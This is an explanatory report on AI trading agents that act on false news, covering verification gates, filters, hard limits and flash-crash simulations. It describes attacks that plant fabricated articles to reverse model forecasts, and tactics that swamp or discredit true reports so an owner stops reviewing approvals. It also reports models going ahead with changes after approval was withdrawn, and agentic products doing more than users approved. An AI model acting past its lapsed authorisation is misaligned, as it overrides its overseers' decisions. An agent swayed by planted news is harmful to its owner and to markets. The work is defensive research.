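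Size gates could greatly reduce how much an agent spends on false news. In Wang and Saxena's two-month simulation, each piece of false good news led the agent to commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend. A gate that limited unverified items to 10% of that buying power would have cut the purchase to $2,000, whether or not the model treated the report as true. The attack success rate counts any change in the number of shares, so it wouldn't show this improvement. A test of a size gate also has to report the dollar amount traded.

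A smaller order limits the damage from a bad decision without making the decision better. In the example of the arrest, a trust score of 0.3 would let the agent sell 90 of its 300 shares at once, for an average loss of $36. If it then sold the other 210 only after a successful check, the whole plan would be worth

0.3 × (−120) + 0.7 × 120 = +$48

That is less than the $120 from waiting with all 300 shares. A partial sale can still make sense because the owner may be wrong about the 30%. If the report was very likely to be true, the agent has avoided part of the loss.

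The limit should apply to the claim, not to each order or post. Otherwise an attacker could publish ten versions of the arrest story, and each would let the agent trade another tenth of the shares.

Asking a person for approval also delays the trade, so the same calculation applies. The person may answer too late or not at all, so the order needs an expiry time. Approval doesn't help much if the person sees only the agent's summary, since human experts also found most of Wan and colleagues' invented evidence credible. An approval screen should therefore show the original item, its source and the result of each check.

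### Should sales face a lower bar?

Owners may be tempted to let an agent sell on weaker evidence than it requires for buying. Selling shares for cash reduces the account's risk, and keeping them could cost most of the investment if a reported fraud is real.

Requiring less evidence to sell than to buy is risky because many hoaxes are designed to make people sell. The false Emulex press release erased $2.2 billion of the company's value in 16 minutes, and all three newer models that Wang and Saxena tested sold when they saw a version of it. If every agent has a lower bar for sales, attackers know to write stories that prompt selling.

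In the October simulation, repeated false reports of an arrest led the agent to sell. The sales lowered risk, reducing the accounts' deepest fall from a peak by an average of 4.1 percentage points. But they also cost $670 to $799 on three of the six stocks, because the agent stayed out of shares that were rising.

A separate rule for sales is unnecessary if the owner estimates the gain and loss for each trade. Selling at once is profitable when the chance of truth exceeds

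loss if false / (gain if true + loss if false)

For the arrest, the threshold is 600 / 1,600, or 37.5%. If a true report would cost the owner $5,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold falls to 600 / 5,600, or about 11%. The larger the loss a sale would avoid, the lower the threshold. Checking first may still be better than selling at once, as it was in the example.

Software also has to confirm that a sale reduces risk, because selling shares the account doesn't hold creates a bet against the market, as happened in Yan and colleagues' experiment. It should check this against the broker's record of positions rather than the agent's description of the order. Automatic sales under fixed loss limits are different because losses in the account trigger them, rather than a news report.

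### What a filter can learn from the text

The fastest check would be a filter that reads only the item itself, since it adds one model call and needs no search. But as Wang and Saxena argue, such a filter can't distinguish a well-made fake from a real report with the same wording, so making it stricter blocks more real reports as well as more fakes.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied systems that search the news and forecast events such as share returns. Adding a fabricated article to the material the model read reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way. A forecast is only one step of a trade, but trading agents face a similar danger. The researchers then showed a model each passage on its own, with the date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated.

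| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |

The models did better than chance, so these fabricated articles must have differed from real ones in some way that a model can detect. When the researchers told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked it out 94% of the time, but a trading agent never gets that information.

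The advantage disappeared when the fake articles were closer to real ones. Zhang and Stadie took genuine articles and changed one fact in each. A filter built from the first three models in the table removed 35% of these altered articles, compared with 34% of genuine passages and 47% of genuine articles that were new to the system. It was no more likely to block an altered story than a true one, as Wang and Saxena's argument predicts. But the altered articles were less persuasive than the invented ones, reversing 32% of opposing forecasts compared with 74% for invented articles in the same system.

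Applying these rates to the arrest example shows when such a filter would help. The figures assume that the filter blocks 47% of true reports and works fast enough that none of the gain is lost to delay.

| Situation | Sell at once | Filter first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of reports are true, and the fakes are invented | −$120 | +$158 |
| 30% are true, and the fakes are altered real articles | −$120 | −$114 |
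| 90% are true, and the fakes are invented | +$840 | +$477 |

The filter is valuable against invented stories from an unreliable source, but it barely helps against altered articles. On a reliable feed, it cuts profit by almost half.

### Real events that models denied

A model that relies on its memory can reject true news because the news is new. On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, a journalist at *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", and Perplexity suggested that the claim probably came from misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

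According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), ChatGPT probably failed because it did not search the web. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. *Wired* had blamed that version's training data, which ended in September 2024, but OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. A safeguard against suspicious questions made Perplexity's answer worse. Its spokesperson said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it.

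An agent with a check like this might have ignored the news while oil prices and Venezuelan bonds reacted to it. Developers can prevent this error by requiring the model to search before it rejects any report. If the search finds nothing and the model's only reason for rejecting the report is that it doesn't recognize the event, the check should return "unresolved" rather than "contradicted".

Models that can search the web may still accept false claims. In February, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about false claims just before publishing its own articles. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window as real. Some models gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's article, but that would be too late for most trades.

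More evidence can help, but models do not always use it. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake news, limits models to evidence available at a given time. The right verdict was "ambiguous" for 3,533 of 4,222 claims (84%) when models had only the earliest evidence, from before the events unfolded, and for 1,412 when the benchmark set timing aside. Yet leading models often chose "ambiguous" even when the evidence showed that a claim was false. An agent that waits whenever the verdict is ambiguous could therefore keep waiting after the answer is available.

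### How an attacker could use a strict check

An agent that refuses to trade is still exposed to the market through the shares it already holds. Someone who wants it to keep those shares can try to make true news fail the check.

Suppose police really have arrested the chief executive, and another executive at the company wants time to sell before the price falls. If the agent blocks any sale when reports conflict, the executive can stop it from selling by posting a convincing denial. The executive could also publish clumsy copies of the true story, full of urgent phrases that filters associate with hoaxes. A program that judges similar items as a group might then discard the genuine report along with the copies. An attacker could also flood the agent with obvious fakes until its owner tires of approval requests and stops reading them or turns the check off.

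Nobody appears to have tested these attacks on a trading agent, but Zhang and Stadie's results suggest that they could work. When they planted two fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions, the models withheld a clear forecast in 31% of cases, compared with 68% when there was no fabricated article. Most of the models' explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged about the direction. The system became more hesitant when the filter was added. Even with no attack under way, only 37% of its confident forecasts remained confident and in the same direction. A strict check can therefore make a system hesitate even if conflicting articles don't make the model do so.

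The agent should apply the same standard to a denial as to the original report. An anonymous post shouldn't cancel a statement it has traced to the company's own website. The agent should also group reports by origin before scoring them, so that bad copies can't lower a genuine report's score. If the agent still can't tell whether the claim is true and the possible loss is large, it can alert its owner or make the small sale that a size gate permits.

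### Comparing checks on genuine shocks

Two hypothetical checks show how much the false positive rate can matter. Both are fast enough to preserve the whole gain, which is still $1,000, and the loss is still $600.

| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Hoaxes blocked | 90% | 70% |
| True reports blocked | 30% | 5% |
| Average result if 30% of reports are true | +$168 | +$159 |
| Average result if 90% of reports are true | +$624 | +$837 |

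Check A is slightly better on an unreliable feed and much worse on a reliable one. To find out which detects hoaxes better, a researcher has to adjust both checks until they block the same share of true reports. If Check A still stops more hoaxes when each blocks 5% of true reports, it is the better detector at that setting.

Wang and Saxena would regard a text-only check as a material improvement if it halved the attack success rate while wrongly blocking at most 5% of real news, but not if it had to block 20% of it to match the star design. However, they tested the star design for false positives on only eight ordinary decisions. Even if it made no mistakes on eight genuine shocks, its true error rate could be as high as 31%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take at least 59 genuine shocks without a mistake.

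The test should pair each invented arrest, resignation or lowered forecast with a real one that has similar wording. The agent should see the real news as it first appeared, before any follow-up, and should hold the same shares and cash in both cases. The researcher can then measure how many of the trades the agent would have made on true news still go through with the check in place.

Zhang and Stadie come closer to this than Wang and Saxena do, because they tested their defences on new, genuine articles and measured how often decisions change without any defence. Besides the filter, they tested a method that divides the news archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and takes the median. A single fake article can then affect only one of the eight forecasts.

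| Defence | Opposing forecasts reversed by one fake, without and with the defence | Decisions changed when there is no attack | Changed by simply running the undefended system again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 74% and 23% | 27% | 18% |
| Eight separate parts | 82% and 14% | 21% | 9% |

The filter appears to change 27% of ordinary decisions, but about 18 percentage points of that could be normal variation in the model's answers. Dividing the archive reduced the response to genuine fresh news by about a third. Four versions of the same false story raised the share of reversed forecasts from 15% to 38%.

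Using both defences together stopped four planted articles, but sixteen altered copies still reversed 18% of opposing forecasts, twice the background rate. The combination also changed 29% of ordinary decisions and needed 48 model calls, compared with one for a single forecast. A trading agent would have to make those calls while the price was moving, so a fair comparison should also record how long each check takes and how much of the gain remains when it finishes.

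## Limits outside the model when a false premise gets through

Even a careful agent will sometimes treat a false report as true, so the last layer of protection can't depend on identifying false reports. This layer is ordinary software between the model and the broker. It enforces hard limits, which are caps on orders, positions or losses that the model cannot override. It can also recheck facts that may have changed, or halt trading.

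### What a hard limit does to a sale

A hard limit is code that compares an order with a fixed number. A line in the prompt that forbids large sales doesn't qualify, because the model may misread it or a planted text may cause the model to ignore it. Suppose an agent tries to sell all 300 of its shares after a false report of an arrest, but the owner has capped sales at 100 shares a day. The software sells 100 and refuses the rest. If those shares sell for $90 each and the price then returns to $100, the owner loses $1,000 instead of $3,000.

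The cap also applies when the report is true, leaving the owner with 200 shares that are losing value. It has to apply to the day's total sales, since an agent could otherwise send three orders for 100 shares each.

None of the seven published academic programs that Wang and Saxena examined enforces a position cap or a loss limit outside the model. The stop-loss in TradingAgents is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its published code contains neither. Two of the programs also run model-written code directly on the owner's computer. That code might be able to change limits stored on the same computer, so limits are safer in a separate system or at the broker.

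### Premises that expire before the order goes out

A premise that holds up when the agent checks it may no longer do so by the time the order reaches the broker. Suppose the agent finds a statement on the company's website about the arrest at 10:00 and asks its owner to approve the sale. At 10:04 the company removes the statement and says that hackers posted it. The owner has seen only the agent's request and genuinely approves the sale at 10:05, although the reason for it is gone.

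*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in agents that write code and manage online services. Security notices for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code describe 17 cases in which an agent did something its approval did not cover. In five, something had changed after the approval. For example, someone could rewrite an approved script, and OpenClaw would run the new version. In the other 12, nothing had changed, and the product did more than the user had approved.

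Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to test five conditions at the moment the action takes effect. Applied to a trade, they might look like this:

| Condition | For the sale of 300 shares |
|---|---|
| The approval still stands | The owner approved the sale and has not withdrawn approval |
| The premises are current | The statement is still on the company's website, and the price is still near $100 |
| Earlier steps are complete | The search for a second source has finished |
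| The action matches the approval | The order is for 300 shares of this company |
| The route is still open | The strategy that proposed the sale is still active |

All five have to belong to the same approval. Say the owner approves a sale at $100, approves another when the price drops to $90, and then withdraws the second approval. Software that looks separately for a live approval and for an approval at the current price will find one of each, even though no live approval covers a sale at $90.

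Models often fail to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that involved preparing and then making a change to a service. The models were told to make the change only if the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the service's owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The table shows how often the models completed the task anyway.

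| Model | No signal | Received a notice | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the tasks.

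In many of the runs in the first column, the models had no means of seeing the change, so the column overstates how careless they were. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible through tools the models already had, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those cases and Sonnet in 9. The last column depends mostly on whether a model checked the status after the change, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12.

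When the service itself tested the conditions, no unauthorised change went through, but this was certain in advance because the rule it applied also defined which changes counted as unauthorised. The timing result is more informative, as the check added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds, so speed is no reason for a trading agent to skip it.

None of these tasks involved trading, and a trading agent can't copy the method completely. The service could test the conditions and make the change in one indivisible step, but nobody can freeze a news page or a share price while an order travels to the exchange. A limit order comes close for the price, because the exchange won't sell below the stated limit. For the news, the software can reopen the source just before it sends the order and let each verdict expire after a short time, but this still leaves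 a small gap between the check and the trade.

### One headline and 400 agents

Limits matter more when many agents read the same false report. In a September 2026 study, Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which up to 800 agents traded one stock for an hour. The agents followed decisions the researchers had already measured in GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The fake headline was the same report of an SEC investigation. Each agent held 300 shares and decided once every four minutes, the time the TradingAgents program had taken to reach a decision.

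The stock is worth $100 throughout. Its price changes each second according to

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + small random noise

The factor λ starts at $0.0004 per share and can rise to five times that when the price has been swinging. A sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a turbulent one. Value traders, who know what the stock is worth, take the other side, buying 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

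The price stops falling when the value traders buy as fast as others sell, so

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

Selling 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes, or 200 a second, would lower the price by about $2.50. In the simulation, it fell 2.6%. The fake headline reaches 14 in 15 agents. If that share of 400 agents sells everything within four minutes, they sell about 467 shares a second, which would lower the price by $5.80. The simulated price fell further, by 9.6%, probably because the orders arrive in blocks of 300 shares and each block moves the price more once the market is turbulent.

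Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. With DeepSeek's decisions, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents followed. The price recovered within minutes, but by then the owners of the 400 agents had lost 5.2% of their holdings by selling at low prices. Anyone who had bet against the stock before posting the headline would have made money.

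### What each control achieved

The researchers then gave the agents three controls, one at a time and together.

- The fast path is an automatic halt triggered by prices, which does not wait for the model to reason. It freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. "Unusually sharp" means more than three times the standard deviation of one-minute price changes in a calm market.
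- The hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, or about $900.
- Corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

They also tested two shocks without false news, a sale of 120,000 shares and a sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes. The second resembles the 2010 US market crash. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents that follow DeepSeek's decisions.

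| Controls | Fake headline | Large sale | Crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration had the best result against the fake headline, but only because Wang and Saxena assumed that the headline had no second source, so no agent could act on it. The false tariff story of 7 April 2025 had several apparent sources within ten minutes. The researchers therefore also tested a corroboration check that failed for some agents. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. When it failed for a quarter of 800, the market crashed in between 80% and 100% of runs. In both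 cases about 200 agents believed the headline, which is enough to cause a crash. With the fast path and hard limits added, the market did not crash in any run, even when corroboration failed for half the agents.

Hard limits alone were less effective against the headline, and 6% of runs still crashed. A position cap doesn't prevent a sale. A loss limit takes effect only after the agent has lost money, and most agents sold before then.

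The fast path did well against all three shocks but raised some false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the agents' own trades sometimes moved the price enough to trigger it. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five cut those figures to 0.2 and 1.5, and with the hard limits in place, the price falls stayed within 1.5 percentage points of those in a market without agents.

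To test whether a halt hurts owners when bad news is true, Wang and Saxena lowered the stock's real value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the fast path and hard limits, the price settled at the new value. But the simulated value traders knew that value at once and bought whenever the price fell below it. Real buyers may stay away for days after an arrest, and an owner who couldn't sell early would then do worse.

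Every agent in these runs had the same controls, which no single owner could arrange. If only one owner's agent had a fast path, that agent would avoid selling into the fall, but the other 399 would still sell. The study doesn't show how much a control helps owners when only a few of them have it.

### Why stop-losses made crashes worse

When an agent exceeded its loss limit in this market, the software stopped it from trading but did not sell its shares. Many investors instead use a stop-loss, which sells the shares. With stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half.

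The first sales pushed the price down far enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered more. The 400 agents together hold 120,000 shares. Even at $50, the value traders buy only 4,000 shares a second, so they can't absorb sales that arrive almost at once. The fast path didn't help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

Wang and Saxena conclude that a loss limit should halt the agent rather than sell, at least when many agents trade the same stock. The choice is harder for a single owner because a halt leaves the account exposed to a share that may keep falling. The software should therefore also alert a person who can decide whether to sell. But even when no other agent holds the stock, a stop-loss can sell at the bottom of a price drop caused by a hoax that the owner's agent never read or had correctly rejected.

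### Why the exchange did not pause trading

US exchanges limit sudden price moves in large stocks through a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, the price can't fall more than 5% below its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The fake headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

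The reason is that the average falls along with the price. Take a price that drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The last five minutes then contain one minute at $100 and four minutes that average $96:

(1 × 100 + 4 × 96) / 5 = 96.80

Five per cent below $96.80 is $91.96, so a price of $92 is just inside the boundary. In the simulation with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 8.2% without triggering a pause. The steeper crash modelled on 2010 triggered about two pauses per run, but the agents still deepened it from 9.2% to 12.9%.

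### How the timing of decisions changed the result

The agents in the main test started at different moments, but they all took four minutes to decide, so nearly all their sales arrived within one four-minute window. Real agents don't share a schedule. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the sales spread out and only 13% of runs with 400 agents crashed, though 97% of runs with 600 agents did.

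Splitting each sale into four orders had a similar effect, preventing crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Having the agents decide faster, every minute, deepened the crash modelled on 2010 from 17.3% to 35.9%. When many agents use quicker models, they sell faster than buyers can respond, so a quicker model may not get its owner out of a falling market sooner.

Most runs used recorded answers, so the researchers checked the method by having Luna make about 10,000 decisions live. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 with 400, matching the earlier results. The number of agents needed to cause a real crash is less certain. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the accounts for outside agents at Robinhood, but all 1,500 would have to own the same stock and react the same way.

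### AllPath's division of work

AllPath, the personal trading agent built by Zhang and Li, gives some idea of how a control behaves over weeks of ordinary use, which a simulated market can't show. Its software, model and human operator each have a separate job.

The software caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day. The value cap never blocks an order that closes an options position, since closing reduces risk. The software also watches prices without calling a model and executes each strategy's rules, such as a stop-loss. Every night, a Claude model reviews the day and may propose changes to those rules. It can't place orders during the review, give itself more authority, or switch a strategy on or off. The operator approves any action the software isn't allowed to take alone, using a screen that compares the current price with the price when the rule was triggered.

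| Layer | What it caught |
|---|---|
| Software | A closing price that was not a number, an unreadable analysis from the model, and three outdated proposals that newer ones had replaced |
| Model | A position cap in the wrong units |
| Operator | Two proposals to buy after a price rise, strategies that nothing was monitoring, and orders recorded without an order number |

Before applying a change, the software compares the strategy file with the copy the model based its proposal on, and cancels the change if even one character differs. Santos-Grueiro recommends this kind of recheck. Zhang and Li added it after a reviewer found that approving an old proposal could silently undo a stop-loss that the operator had since tightened.

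For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve every change the nightly review proposed. He accepted four and rejected two. Both rejected proposals were well formed, but he believed semiconductor shares were in a temporary upswing and the agent should wait for lower prices. A typical decision took 8.8 hours, which is acceptable for changing a strategy but far too slow for a sale on breaking news.

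For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed the software's tests, and all 56 did. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added in this period, typically after eight days. Human review therefore happened after the rules took effect. A removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, since the operator sometimes reorganised a strategy for other reasons.

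AllPath also has a circuit breaker that makes changes wait for approval again if the account falls too far below its peak. It never tripped, so nobody knows how well it works. The price watcher checked the market only every 15 to 60 minutes, which is slow for catching a hoax like the one about Emulex, whose shares fell in 16 minutes.

The evidence comes from one system with one operator, Zhang. AllPath ran two accounts, one with simulated money and one that mirrored Zhang's real holdings but never placed an order. The trial included no planted news. Its record is useful mainly for the failures it revealed, the worst of which passed every automatic test before a person noticed them.

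### What the market-access rules require

Firms that trade by computer have had to keep such limits for years. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, whose text appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016).

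| | Rule 15c3-5 (US) | RTS 6 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Brokers and dealers with direct access to a trading venue, including those that pass this access on to customers | Investment firms that trade by algorithm, and firms that give clients direct electronic access |
| Limits on orders | A credit or capital limit for each customer, limits on price and size, and a block on apparent duplicates | Limits on price, on the value and size of an order, and on the number of messages |
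| Stopping | No kill switch specified | The firm must be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once |
| Control of the limits | The broker, directly and exclusively, with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves | The firm, and an access provider must apply its own limits to clients' orders |
| Supervision | A yearly review that the chief executive certifies | Real-time alerts within five seconds, and a yearly self-assessment |

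RTS 6 also requires a trading system to switch off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm must compare its trading logs with the records of its brokers and trading venues, which would expose a mistaken belief about what an account holds.

Neither rule requires anyone to check whether the news behind an order is true. The agent's sale of 300 shares after a false report would pass their checks, because the size is ordinary, the price is the market price, the order isn't a duplicate and the customer owns the shares. A kill switch wouldn't undo the sale, since it cancels only orders that haven't been filled.

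The US rule requires brokers to limit their own financial exposure. A customer who sells shares for cash exposes the broker to very little, so a limit that satisfies the rule could be far higher than the owner would choose. Neither rule imposes these duties on a private customer who connects an agent, or on the company that built the model, unless that company is itself a broker or an investment firm.

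### What regulators and legislators said in 2026

In February, Senator Mark Warner asked the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, whether banks and brokers had proper guardrails for AI agents. Atkins shared the concern but replied that people were "still experimenting", according to FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing*. In June, Warner (2026) urged the US Treasury to bring the interested parties together, arguing that unclear rules put financial institutions and their customers at risk.

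Seven Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Atkins a more detailed letter on 23 June (Foster and Sherman, 2026). Their 13 questions included whether the SEC had required limits on positions and order sizes, and whether it had assessed the risk that agents could act on hallucinated, outdated or manipulated information, or on rumours from social media. They requested answers by 31 July, but nobody had reported a public reply when Finder reviewed the brokers' terms in August.

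Other authorities have mostly pointed to existing rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, listed autonomous agents among its main concerns for 2026 and expects firms to supervise them like any other technology. In October the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance, which might come "too limited and too late" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). Two weeks later, four regulators, apparently British, said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy (Poultney, 2026, *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*).

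### Who bears the loss

The brokers' terms put the risk of an agent's trades on the customer. Robinhood's customers accept all the risk of trades that an agent makes. Public makes the customer solely responsible for verifying an agent's instructions before activating it, and Webull accepts no liability for losses from decisions directed by AI. Coinbase's separate advisory product is a registered investment adviser with a legal duty to act in its clients' interest, but its customers still take full responsibility for their own trading.

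Investor insurance doesn't cover losses from trades based on false information. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash, when a US broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or losses from bad advice. If an agent at a solvent broker sells 300 shares because of a hoax, the customer has no claim because no assets are missing.

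The terms may not settle a broker's legal duties. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe*, Robinhood classes outside agents as third-party tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit. The House letter asks whether that changes any of a broker's duties under securities law. For order limits, at least, the text of Rule 15c3-5 makes no exception for orders from an outside program, so a broker with market access has to apply its limits whether a person or an agent wrote the order. But a broker can meet that duty and still execute a sale based on a false report, and the customer would bear the loss.
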